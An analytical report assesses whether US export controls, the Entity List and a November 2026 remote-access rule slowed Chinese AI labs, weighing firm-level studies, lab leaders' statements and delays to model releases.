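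Funding can also rise in response to restrictions. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, a study of publicly traded Chinese manufacturers, found that companies on the Entity List spent more intensively on research and development, partly because the government gave them more subsidies. If chip controls bring a laboratory extra state funding that offsets some of the damage, an analysis that holds funding constant will overstate the controls' effect. Restrictions on capital can also cause a shortage of compute, since chips cost money. When a laboratory says it lacks chips, we can't tell from that alone whether it would have bought more if American investors had been free to fund it.

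### Event studies

An *event study* compares an outcome shortly before and shortly after an event. It attributes the change to the event, assuming the earlier pattern would otherwise have continued. This works only if nothing else that affects the outcome happens in the same period and nobody acted on the news beforehand. Studying a shorter period makes other influences less likely but misses slow effects, which is a poor trade-off for AI models because they take months to plan and train.

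Developers' online activity changes faster. Jin and colleagues counted how often people copied software projects on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, in the weeks around four American policy events. Copies of language-model projects rose by an average of 0.143 per project per week in the group they associated with China, and by 0.012 in the American group. They also compared language-model projects with other software to remove changes that affected all Chinese activity on the site.

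The result is weak evidence about the effects of export controls. One of the four events was the CHIPS and Science Act, which mainly subsidises chip factories in the United States. Another was the rule of 2 December 2024, but DeepSeek's release of V3 later that month could have prompted a burst of copying on its own. The researchers inferred location from the time of day, assigning activity up to the 17:00 hour to China and later activity to the United States. If those times are in universal time, as GitHub's records normally are, the Chinese group includes the European working day. Even with perfect location data, the study would measure interest in open models, not how quickly Chinese models improved.

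### Difference-in-differences

*Difference-in-differences* adds a comparison group. If blacklisted firms' revenue falls from 100 to 80 while similar firms' revenue rises from 100 to 110, the estimated effect is −30, because the blacklisted firms' revenue would presumably have risen by 10 as well. The two groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes that they would have followed parallel trends without the restriction. It also assumes that the restriction does not affect the comparison group.

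Liu and colleagues had an unusually good comparison group. The draft of the 2007 rule covered 77 categories of products, and the government removed 18 after a review. They followed 10,382 firms and compared those that had imported any of the 59 controlled products with those that had imported only the removed ones. Relative to the comparison group, affected firms increased research spending by 49.1% and patent applications by 41.3%. But the government considered the products' military uses and whether China could buy them elsewhere when choosing which to remove, so importers of the controlled products may have differed in other ways. When the researchers matched firms more closely on past performance, the increase in patents remained, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant.

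Officials deliberately put important firms on the Entity List, so simply comparing listed firms with unlisted ones would be misleading. In a study by Albertson and colleagues at the research organisation MITRE, companies that were later blacklisted had average revenue of about 700 million yuan, nearly five times the average for other firms. The study therefore compared each year's newly listed firms with firms that were not on the list at the time, giving more weight to those that resembled the listed ones. On average, listing reduced revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and assets by 36%, with no clear effect on solvency.

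These estimates cover only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese entries on the list, because each firm needed enough financial data, including at least three years after listing. They therefore leave out firms that closed or stopped reporting soon after listing, which makes the finding on solvency less reassuring. The three-year requirement also excluded companies listed in 2023 and 2024, when the United States added almost 500 from China.

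Applying the method to AI laboratories is much harder. The chip rules cover every company headquartered in China, so there is no unrestricted Chinese laboratory for comparison. An analyst could instead compare laboratories that had large chip stockpiles with those that had small ones. But a laboratory that bought 10,000 chips before the controls probably also had more money or foresight than its rivals, and either could explain why it built better models later.

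### Synthetic control

When no single country or firm follows the same trend as the affected one, researchers can use *synthetic control*, which compares it with an average of several unaffected countries or firms, weighted so that the average closely tracks the affected one before the restriction. The gap between the two afterwards is the estimated effect. This method requires a long record from before the restriction, and the average must still show what would have happened without it.

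Chinese AI meets neither condition for a synthetic-control study. The ECI has no record from before the controls to match. The choice of comparison countries is also a problem, because a weighted average can't be higher than its highest member. Only the United States is ahead of China, so any average that matched China's performance would have to include the United States, whose companies are also affected by the controls. No synthetic-control study of Chinese AI capability seems to exist.

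Liu and colleagues used a relative of the method, synthetic difference-in-differences, to check their results for the 2007 rule. The estimated increases in innovation were similar in size to those in their main analysis, but several were no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to the smaller sample, since the method needs complete data for every firm in every year. A sample of a few AI laboratories would be far smaller.

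### Why the firm-level studies disagree

Studies disagree on whether the Entity List increases or reduces innovation. Cao and colleagues found a fall in patents. In *Export controls and innovation performance*, Anwar, Hu and colleagues (2024) matched blacklisted Chinese firms with similar ones and found that the list stimulated innovation. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* also found an increase in innovation, with more patents and research spending among companies traded on Chinese stock exchanges between 2017 and 2022.

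Differences in samples could explain some of this. Companies on the stock exchange may find it easier to get subsidies and raise money than the broader group in the World Bank study. It also matters which patents each study counted. Cao and colleagues counted only full invention patents, while Liu and colleagues' study of the 2007 rule also counted utility models, which cover smaller improvements and are easier to get.

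Some of the increases are also less impressive than they look. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* reports a 16.58% rise in research intensity in the year after listing. Researchers usually calculate intensity by dividing research spending by revenue. If this study did the same, a 14% fall in revenue would produce that rise with no increase in research spending, and Albertson and colleagues estimated that revenue fell 35% in the first year. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese suppliers of the controlled products increased related patents by 361%, but this was a rise from only about 0.02 patents per firm each year to 0.09.

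Another much-cited study, CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, examined whether the controls had hurt the sellers. It covered 30 semiconductor companies, all from the United States or allied countries. Abiri nevertheless cites it in a passage on how Chinese firms adapted, as evidence that export controls strengthened the firms they affected. Companies affected by the October 2022 controls raised research spending by 68% over the following two years, compared with the two years before, while unaffected ones raised it by 27%. CSIS could not compare patents for that period, because patent offices publish applications only after 18 months. After the 2019 restrictions on Huawei, patent filings rose by 21% among affected companies and 12% among the others.

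The CSIS study shows no sign that the controls reduced innovation among the sellers, but it can't show that they increased it. The October 2022 controls affected companies that sold chips and equipment for AI, and ChatGPT appeared the following month. Demand for their products soared, which breaks the assumption that affected and unaffected companies would have followed parallel trends without the controls. CSIS gives the AI boom as a possible explanation.

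### Patents and spending are not model capability

Better firm-level studies would still leave much uncertainty about which restrictions slowed Chinese AI, because research spending and patents are poor measures of AI progress. Spending is an input, and it can rise without adding compute if a laboratory has to pay smugglers twice the normal price for chips. Patents are closer to an output, but companies file them to protect sales as well as to record discoveries. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that American patent applications in China fell by 12 to 40% in restricted fields compared with others. This doesn't necessarily mean that Americans became less inventive in those fields, since a company has less reason to patent a product in a country where it can't sell it. AI laboratories also keep many of their methods secret or publish them freely instead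 of patenting them.

Comparing blacklisted firms with unlisted ones also doesn't measure the national effect. Suppose a blacklisted company loses 10 units of sales to an unlisted Chinese rival of the same size. Difference-in-differences gives an effect of −20, although total Chinese sales haven't changed. The method can also understate the damage. Cao and colleagues found that patenting fell modestly among unlisted Chinese firms in the same fields as blacklisted ones, so using such firms as the comparison group would miss part of the damage.

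The studies also estimate averages, while the lag between the two countries depends on the best Chinese model, which comes from one or two laboratories. A restriction could halve the revenue of a hundred electronics companies without delaying that model, or delay the leading laboratory by months without visibly changing an average across thousands of firms.

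## What do Chinese labs say is holding them back, and how far can they be believed?

The people who run China's leading AI labs know more about what slows them down than company statistics can show. Since 2024, several have discussed it in public or in meetings that later leaked. Almost all mention chips, and most also mention something American restrictions don't control, such as a dislike of risky research. Many had a reason to prefer one explanation over another.

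### Liang Wenfeng in 2024 and 2026

The best-known statement comes from Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek. In July 2024 an interviewer from a publication owned by the Chinese media company 36Kr asked him whether he planned to raise money. According to the translation in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he answered that money had never been the problem and that bans on shipments of advanced chips were.

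Liang named other weaknesses in the same interview. He estimated that the best Chinese developers needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. Worse model designs and training methods doubled the compute they needed, and getting less out of their data doubled it again. This is a gap in know-how, although it matters more when chips are scarce. When the interviewer suggested that few Chinese companies could afford to innovate, Liang replied that they had enough capital but lacked confidence and didn't know how to organise talented people.

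In July 2026, minutes of a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors spread online. Zhang reported in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that Liang had attributed every difference between China and the US in talent, models and applications to computing power. Liang put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies, with about one-twentieth of their compute. CAISI estimated a shorter lag of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months.

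Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the minutes when Zhang wrote, and Fortune (2026) noted that Bloomberg had not verified the posts about them. But there is some indirect support for the minutes. Two months before the leak, TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported that Liang had told investors he would put research ahead of profit, which is also a theme of the minutes. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that he paused a new funding round in anger at the leak, which would be an odd response to a forgery. The minutes are probably genuine, but the wording has passed through a note-taker and, in English, a translator.

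### The AGI-Next summit

On 10 January 2026, Lin Junyang (Justin Lin) spoke as technical lead of Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, at AGI-Next, a meeting held in Beijing by Tsinghua University and the developer Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai). He said that American compute might be 10 to 100 times China's. He added that American companies put a huge amount of their compute into research on the next generation of models, while his team used the vast majority of its compute to deliver services to customers. When the moderator asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years, Lin said 20% and called that very optimistic. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) and a separate translation, Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026), agree on the figure and the point about delivery.

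Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, warned that the gap between China and the United States might still be widening. He reasoned that most American models are closed, so China's success with open models could give a false impression that it has caught up. Geopolitechs quotes a milder version of the remark, in which he says the gap may not have narrowed. He doesn't blame chips for the gap in either version.

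Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, thought a Chinese company had quite a good chance of taking the lead. The structural obstacles he named were hardware, above all the lithography machines that print circuits onto chips, and a shortage of Chinese business customers willing to pay for AI. But he thought it mattered more that too few people in China would make very risky bets. He said researchers there quickly master a method once someone has proved it works, but hesitate over open problems such as getting a model to keep learning after training. Lin also thought wealthy Chinese investors preferred safe projects, though he saw younger researchers becoming bolder.

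### Lambert's visits

Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in spring 2026. In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, he wrote that they were desperate for Nvidia chips, that the shortage limited everyone's progress, and that they would obviously buy more if they could. They spoke well of Huawei's chips and other alternatives for running finished models.

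Lambert did not rank chips above the other problems he heard about. Chinese laboratories told him that China's data industry sold relatively poor products, so their researchers spent a good deal of time building their own training environments, which are sets of simulated tasks on which a model can practise and be graded. American companies reportedly pay more than $10 million for a single environment. Some technical leaders also doubted that Chinese research would soon become more original, because that would require changes to education and incentives.

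Liang made a similar complaint about data to his investors. He said half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling it, according to the translation of the question-and-answer session in The Low Down (2026). Liang also thought China was dividing its resources among far too many companies building the same kind of model, whereas the United States had perhaps three. That problem would remain even if Washington lifted every restriction. None of these speakers described electricity as scarce, and Yao counted it among China's strengths.

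They also did not describe losing access to American models as a serious obstacle. Lambert's hosts may not have been much affected, since all the developers he mentions used Anthropic's Claude despite the ban on its use in China. They might also have had reasons not to discuss how much they depended on it.

### What each speaker stood to gain

Every speaker had an audience to persuade, and some of their likely biases point in opposite directions. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, contrasts with the laboratory leaders. He argued in June 2025 that China could shrug off American controls through open-source design and new ways of packaging chips (Lim, 2025, *China can shrug off U.S. tech controls*). Huawei sells the chips that would replace Nvidia's, so he had a commercial reason to say this.

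| Speaker | Possible motive | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Liang, 2024 interview | Explaining why DeepSeek sought no investors | Understates the need for money |
| Liang, 2026 investor meeting | Showing investors that more spending would close the gap | Overstates compute, understates faults within DeepSeek |
| Lin | Explaining why Qwen trails, and winning it more of Alibaba's chips | Overstates compute and delivery pressure |
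| Tang | Reassuring shareholders, but also seeking government help | Unclear |
| Yao | Representing Tencent in a new job | Overstates China's prospects |
| Lambert's hosts | Impressing foreign visitors | Understates internal problems |
| Ren | Selling Chinese chips | Understates the harm done by controls |

Chinese labs' complaints of a chip shortage make more sense as lobbying aimed at Beijing or at a lab's own parent company than at Washington. Beijing has held back chips that Washington had cleared, and a company such as Alibaba divides its chips among several businesses. A lab that wanted Washington to lift its export controls would do better to call them futile, because evidence that the controls hurt Chinese labs is an argument for keeping them.

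Loyalty to the national effort usually encourages people to play down China's weaknesses. In a state television discussion of January 2026, translated in Geopolitechs' *A CCTV conversation*, the entrepreneur Wang Qian said that most people now accepted that China had talent comparable to America's, while gaps remained in computing power and semiconductors. Because the admission about chips goes against that loyalty, it is better evidence than the praise for Chinese talent.

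Another visitor on Lambert's trip warned in Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* that their hosts were doing their best to make a good impression. A reader who said they worked at one of the labs commented under Lambert's post that the rivalry between labs was real, and that people may have hidden it from him. They could also have hidden failed training runs or poor management. A shortage of Nvidia chips is easier to admit because it does not reflect badly on the staff.

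### Which statements deserve more weight

A statement is more credible if the speaker has a legal duty to be accurate, if it goes against the speaker's interests, if it gives a figure others can check, or if it matches what the company does.

When Zhipu and the Chinese developer MiniMax prepared to sell shares in Hong Kong in late 2025, they had a legal duty not to mislead investors, and a company that does so in a prospectus can face penalties. Zhipu lost 2.36 billion yuan ($329 million) in the first half of 2025 on revenue of $27.3 million. Caixin Global (2025) attributes the loss to high development costs, especially for computing power. In the risk factors of its draft prospectus, published by the Hong Kong stock exchange (HKEX), MiniMax attributed a rise in its spending up to 2024 mainly to its growing use of outside cloud services for training, and said it expected its expenses and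 losses to keep growing.

These disclosures are reliable evidence that compute is expensive, but not that it is unavailable. MiniMax's spending rose because it could rent more. The controls might have raised the price, but the company would have had large bills anyway. Risk factors are also a poor guide to which problem matters most, because companies list every danger they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits. Zhipu had a further problem because the United States had put it on the Entity List in January 2025. eWeek's *Zhipu Leads China's 'AI Tigers' With Hong Kong IPO* says this limited its access to some American technologies and suppliers. A prospectus is also a sales document, and Zhipu's draft, also published by HKEX, presents the company's ability to work with many kinds of computing hardware as a strength.

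Tang's warning is credible because it went against his interests. He had just taken Zhipu public, and its new shareholders can't have enjoyed hearing that the Americans might be pulling further ahead. Lin called the question about China's chances dangerous, since speakers at such events are not supposed to dampen the mood, but he still gave a low number. Both remarks are good evidence of what the two men believed about the gap. They are weaker evidence about its cause, because Lin risked nothing by blaming a lack of compute.

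Liang's riskiest remark in the minutes concerns how DeepSeek gets its chips. Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950 chips, fewer than larger internet companies received. According to ChinaTalk, Liang said those companies needed Huawei's chips more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". He presumably expected the remark to stay private, since it could invite American enforcement against DeepSeek's suppliers. It also qualifies his 2024 complaint, because the bans evidently had not cut DeepSeek off from restricted chips, though they may have limited how many it could get and raised the price.

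Liang's figures are also useful because outsiders can check his counts of 20,000 Nvidia chips and 16,000 Huawei chips against independent estimates of Chinese compute. Lin's range of 10 to 100 times is too wide to check closely. His 20% forecast is precise, but it concerns a single event, so no outcome could show that it was wrong.

### Job advertisements and purchases

Job advertisements are a good check on public statements, because a lab that misdescribes its work will attract the wrong applicants. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) examined vacancies at DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Zhipu, ByteDance and Alibaba for Epoch AI in June 2026.

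The advertisements support the claim that these companies still depend on Nvidia. ByteDance wanted an engineer to speed up its main system for running models, using software made for Nvidia's chips. In another advertisement, it favoured candidates who knew Huawei's Ascend chips or those of Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer. Zhipu's recruiters boasted that it had trained an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Chinese chips. But that model has 16 billion parameters, or weights, and Zhipu's largest models probably have 10 to 100 times as many. The researchers' best guess is that Chinese laboratories often run models on domestic chips but rarely use them for the first and longest stage of training large models. That fits what Lambert heard and contradicts the most confident version of Ren's claim.

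Start-ups were also trying to get more compute. Moonshot was hiring people to procure cloud services and data centres, MiniMax was building its own data centres, and DeepSeek was recruiting for a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The job advertisements don't show how many chips any company has, and they contain nothing about renting chips abroad, which a company might prefer not to advertise.

The findings on talent are harder to interpret. Chinese vacancies required an average of 1.6 years' experience, against 5.5 at American laboratories. Part of the difference comes from counting some vacancies with no stated requirement as zero. Among the Chinese vacancies that stated one, the average was 3.4 years. Low requirements could mean that experienced people are scarce. They could also be a choice, since the Chinese government presses universities to find jobs for graduates on campus, and Liang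 has said that DeepSeek hires for ability rather than experience. He also said that the team behind its V2 model included nobody who had returned from overseas. Lambert thought the many students working at Chinese laboratories were an advantage because they adapted quickly to new methods.

Purchases are stronger evidence of a chip shortage than vacancies, because they cost more. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) summarises a Chinese press report from June 2026 that large Chinese technology companies were increasingly buying Nvidia's B300 directly instead of through intermediaries, even though the controls forbid them the chip. Companies would be unlikely to take that legal risk if Chinese chips served them equally well.

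DeepSeek's fundraising fits Liang's remark about money less well. In late May 2026 the company closed its first outside funding round, worth more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). The Information (2026) reported that alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model had led it to raise the money. Liang may still have been right in 2024, when frontier models cost much less to train. But by 2026 his account had changed. According to Zhang, Liang said that the largest American models used about 800 billion parameters at a time, compared with tens of billions in China's most advanced models, and that DeepSeek could not afford to train a model as large as the American ones even if it spent all its new funding on compute. Lifting the chip controls alone would not solve that problem unless it made compute far cheaper.

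The shortage of research compute at Qwen that Lin complains about is also partly the result of Alibaba's decision to serve paying customers. The company rents computing power to other businesses, and Wu and colleagues name it as one of the cloud providers available to Chinese start-ups. Suppose that delivery takes 80% of a team's chips and research gets the other 20%. Cutting delivery to 60% would double the compute for research without any new chips. If the team instead received 10% more chips and used them all to serve customers, research would gain nothing.

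### What a laboratory can't know about itself

Even an honest speaker may not know which input is the binding constraint. People usually report the input that has given them the most trouble overall, or the most trouble recently. The binding constraint is the input on which extra spending would improve the model most. Suppose a lab spends 70% of its budget on compute and 10% on data. If another $10 million of compute would raise its model's score by one point, and another $10 million of data would raise it by two, data is the binding constraint, even though compute takes up most of the budget. None of the speakers compared inputs in this way.

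The question can also shape the answer. In his 2024 remark, Liang ranked chips above money because the interviewer had asked about money. In the investor meeting, he first said that DeepSeek couldn't afford as much high-quality data labelling as American companies. When an investor asked whether the new funding would help, he replied that labelling was limited by time, not by money or chips. He might have meant that the new funding had already solved the first problem. But someone could quote the first answer alone as evidence of a shortage of capital, or the second alone as evidence of a late start.

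Wanting more Nvidia chips doesn't distinguish Chinese laboratories from American ones either, since American laboratories would presumably also take more if they could get them. The important difference is how much faster each would progress with the extra chips. A laboratory could learn this by comparing its progress before and after a large delivery. When Liang met his investors, DeepSeek had received most of its chips too recently for him to know what difference they would make.

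Yao is the only one of these speakers known to have worked at a leading laboratory in both countries, and he considered attitudes to risk more important than hardware. His experience makes his opinion more credible, but it doesn't separate the effects of the two. Lin observed that laboratories with plenty of chips can train many models that turn out to be useless, while those with few must use them carefully. Researchers might therefore avoid risky projects because they lack the compute for experiments that may fail. If so, more chips would also make Chinese research bolder, and part of what Yao attributed to culture would be an effect of the chip controls. If the caution has other causes, such as the schools and incentives that Lambert's hosts described, laboratories would mostly use extra chips to do proven things on a larger scale.

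## What do delayed model releases reveal?

Release dates are harder to distort than statements in interviews, because anyone can check whether a model has come out. If a lab's releases slow soon after a restriction takes effect, and labs that depend less on the restricted input keep their usual pace, the restriction is a likely cause. This is a difference-in-differences comparison of Chinese labs, some of which rent far more computing power abroad than others, and some of which rely more on answers from American models.

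Suppose a lab that trains its models abroad usually takes six months between major releases, but takes ten after Washington restricts foreign rentals. If the interval at a lab with its own data centres grows from six months to seven over the same period, the estimated effect of the restriction is 4 − 1 = 3 months.

Release dates have weaknesses as evidence too. A lab that is short of chips can train a smaller model and release it on time, so its dates would show no slowdown even though the model was worse than planned. The time between major releases also depends on which releases count as major. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, a year after K2 but only six months after K2.5. Outsiders usually learn of a planned date from unnamed insiders, if at all, and even a confirmed delay may have nothing to do with restrictions, because engineers miss deadlines for many ordinary reasons.

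### DeepSeek between R1 and V4

DeepSeek released R1, the reasoning model that made it famous, in January 2025. Its next model generation, V4, came out in late April 2026, 16 months after V3. The gap between V2 and V3, both released in 2024, was less than eight months.

The best-known explanation for the delay of DeepSeek's R2 model is trouble with Huawei's chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's after the success of R1, R2's predecessor. DeepSeek tried to train R2 on Ascend chips but could not complete a successful run, even with a team of Huawei engineers at its offices. It therefore went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model. According to the newspaper, these problems were the main reason DeepSeek missed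 a release planned for May.

The same article also attributed the delay to data labelling that took longer than expected and to Liang Wenfeng, who was unhappy with the model's progress and wanted more time. In August 2025, DeepSeek released V3.1, which combined ordinary answers and step-by-step reasoning in one model and removed much of the need for a separate R2. Part of the apparent delay may therefore reflect a decision to drop R2. The company had never publicly promised R2 for May, and it kept improving its existing generation of models, releasing V3.2 in December.

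DeepSeek's own statements suggest that a lack of compute delayed its models, but they do not link the delays to Huawei. In its technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it had been trained with less compute, and said it planned to use more. That explains a weaker model rather than a late one, but a lab that waits for more chips will also release its models late. The leaked minutes of Liang's investor meeting support this explanation, because most of the Nvidia chips he described arrived after V4 came out.

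Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025, and Moonshot and Zhipu both released strong models that July. These companies faced the same American chip rules as DeepSeek, and Zhipu was also on the Entity List. The rules alone therefore can't explain why DeepSeek slowed down while its rivals did not. Something particular to DeepSeek must have contributed, such as its attempt to use Huawei's chips, its small stock of Nvidia chips, or its founder's standards.

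If the attempt to use Huawei's chips was the main cause of DeepSeek's delay, the Chinese and American governments share the responsibility. Beijing encouraged the switch, but it would have had less reason to do so if Chinese companies could have relied on buying from Nvidia. The American controls may therefore have delayed DeepSeek indirectly. Attributing the delay to those controls assumes that Beijing would not have promoted Huawei anyway.

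A failed training run delays one release by a few months, after which the lab can return to its old pace, whereas a lasting shortage lengthens every interval between releases. One late release isn't enough to tell the two apart, so the date of V5 will be more informative than the date of V4 was.

### What followed when Washington allowed more chips

If a shortage of chips slows releases, a larger supply should speed them up. The US government has twice reopened chip sales to China, with the H20 in summer 2025 and the H200 from December 2025, but neither case clearly shows whether a larger supply speeds up releases.

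The H20 was a poor test because it is a weak chip for training. Nvidia cut its processing power so far that a buyer needs almost seven of them to match one H100, although its fast memory makes it useful for running finished models. Its return could have helped labs serve more customers without releasing their next models sooner. V3.1 came out in the same month as the first new H20 licences, but DeepSeek must have trained it earlier, so the timing is not evidence that the licences sped up its release.

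The H200 is strong enough for training, but Chinese companies got it late and only briefly. Beijing let the first ones in in August 2026, and Nvidia had stopped shipping them by 17 November. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, before any arrived. Tencent previewed Hy4, the latest of its Hunyuan models, on 28 August and released the finished version on 4 November, so H200s could have helped only with the last stages of its development. The 10,000 or so that several large internet companies reportedly received should have more effect on the models of early 2027.

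Beijing's reluctance makes both episodes harder to interpret, because chips that Washington licenses may not reach Chinese labs. Suppose that a full supply of H200s would bring a lab's next model forward by four months, but Beijing lets in only a quarter of them. If the effect is proportional, the model arrives one month early. An analyst who looks only at Washington's decision would conclude that chips matter little. Dividing the one-month gain by the share delivered gives the effect of a full supply (1 ÷ 0.25 = 4 months), but this requires reliable delivery figures. The published figures conflict, including over the 600,000 chips reportedly stored in Hong Kong.

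Even good figures would be subject to selection bias. Beijing approves imports case by case and may favour the companies it considers strongest. Those companies might have released better models sooner even without the extra chips.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The most important recent test began in November 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted *remote access*, or renting advanced chips in data centres abroad. The department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing chip restrictions. BIS filed the rule on 16 November and put it into force three days later, before a public comment period that lasts until 19 January 2027.

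According to Morrison Foerster, the rule requires a licence from anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips knowing that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement applies to data centres anywhere in the world. It also covers chips already installed if the operator later starts using them to provide such companies with "significant" computing power, though the rule does not forbid renting as such.

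The threshold is 12 million units of *total processing performance*, or TPP. A chip's TPP is how many trillion operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The threshold is therefore equivalent to 758 H100s, or 333 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000 each. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, rounds these counts to 750 and 330.

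Having 758 chips is enough to do useful research but not to train a leading model quickly. DeepSeek's V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same processing power as H100s. On 758 chips, the final training run would have lasted 3,678 hours, or about five months. A model that needed ten times as much computing would take more than four years.

Chinese labs can't easily avoid the limit by spreading a training run over several sites, because the rule adds together "linked" data centres, meaning those that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. A lab could still rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected operators for experiments or for serving customers. But the threshold appears to count all of a data centre's Chinese customers together, so two labs renting from the same operator would have to share the allowance.

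The rule also requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt. This requirement limits the growth of data centres in places where Chinese companies might rent chips, whoever the customers are. The rule also makes it harder for foreign factories to show that an advanced chip does not need a licence, which could reduce what some Chinese chip designers can have made abroad. Any later slowdown that analysts attribute to "the rule" could therefore have come from limits on rented chips, new data centres or Chinese-designed chips.

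Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". Some operators may stop serving these companies sooner, partly because the rule also contains what Morrison Foerster call contestable assertions about the legal status of earlier arrangements.

### The delays reported in November

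A week after the rule took effect, anonymous sources told Reuters that two leading start-ups expected trouble with their next models (published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

Zhipu planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but fell behind schedule, according to two people. One of them said this was partly because American companies' safeguards against distillation were becoming more effective. Zhipu then hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but the same person said the new rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

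Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 months or more if it lost all access to overseas compute. Constantin (2026) notes in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that this would move Kimi K4 to about the middle of 2027. A person familiar with the company said safeguards had already slowed Moonshot's work, and it had begun to use models from Google and Meta instead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

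Tencent spoke earlier and publicly, on its earnings call of 18 November, two days after the Commerce Department filed the rule. When an analyst asked about the rule, the company's president, Martin Lau, called it unfortunate and said that it set everyone in China back, according to a translation of his answer from the Chinese commentary *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026). He added that training would suffer and that the next version of Hunyuan might take longer. Another executive, James Mitchell, said that Tencent could run its finished models very effectively on a surprisingly small number of Chinese chips.

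Alibaba expects to train its next model on chips made in China, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg broadcast. It also expects its cloud business to grow more slowly over the coming year and return to its earlier pace in 2028. Alibaba did not announce a delay to the model. Its plan to train on Chinese chips resembles the one DeepSeek reportedly abandoned in 2025, but Alibaba will use newer chips.

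### Did the new restrictions cause the delays?

Of these delays, only GLM-5.5's had begun by the end of November. The rule could not have caused its slip from November to the end of the year. A model due in November would have had to be nearly complete when the Commerce Department filed the rule on the 16th, and existing rentals could continue into February.

Safeguards against distillation are a plausible cause of the delay. Zhou dates a new set of Anthropic safeguards to October 2026, when Zhipu would have been finishing the model, a stage at which another model's answers are especially useful. But the evidence is a statement by one anonymous person, who said the safeguards were "partly" responsible. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the 750-billion-parameter model on which Zhipu built GLM-5.4. A lab attempting such a large increase might well run late without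 any new restriction. Zhipu would also find it less embarrassing to blame American safeguards than to admit to a failed training run.

GLM-5.5's possible further slip into 2027 shows why the effects of the safeguards and the rule are hard to separate. Suppose that the safeguards delayed the model by one month, from the end of November to the end of December, and that the rule then delays it by another three. Without the safeguards, the model would have come out in November, before the rule had any effect. Dropping the safeguards would therefore have saved all four months, while dropping the rule would have saved three. These last-in effects add up to seven months, although the model is only four months late. The first-in effects, meaning the delay each would cause alone, are one month for the safeguards and zero for the rule.

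This interaction has a cause besides timing. According to a Reuters story of 17 November, carried by Deccan Chronicle as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), distillation could undercut the chip controls because it lets developers build on their American rivals' work. If so, a lab that loses compute needs American models' answers more than before. Washington restricted overseas compute just as the American companies were making those answers harder to get.

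Moonshot's delay is a forecast, and it would reach 12 months or more only if the company lost overseas access "entirely", which the rule does not require. Moonshot could still rent below the threshold, and some operators may get licences. The company is also looking for capacity in Europe, although the limit on data centres applies there too. The forecast depends heavily on what Moonshot counts as a major release. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, so another six-month interval would make K4 due in mid-January 2027. A release in mid-2027 would be six months late by that standard, even though K3 also came out a year after K2.

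Tencent's statement is also a forecast, made before the rule had taken effect, but it is more credible than an anonymous one because misleading investors would be illegal. The executives had some reason to lower expectations, though, because revenue had grown by a disappointing 8% and adjusted operating profit had fallen by 6%. The American rule gave them a convenient explanation for a model that might have been late anyway.

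A year earlier, Sun reported in *Tencent Says It Has Sufficient GPUs for HunYuan Model* that Tencent considered its chip supply sufficient for internal use. Lau said then that Tencent put its own needs first when chips were scarce, and that the shortage was holding back its cloud business instead. The change in Lau's account since then supports the view that the compute available for training has changed.

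The rule may not have been the only cause. Lau said on the call that Tencent faced constraints on both the compute it built and the compute it rented, according to TMTPost's *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型* (2026). A limit on foreign rentals explains only the constraint on rented compute. The day before, Nvidia had disclosed that it was no longer shipping H200s to China, which would affect companies' own data centres. Chinese companies therefore faced two separate reductions in chip supply in the same week. AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026), published by Deccan Chronicle, linked the threat to Chinese labs with the fallout from a scandal at Nvidia.

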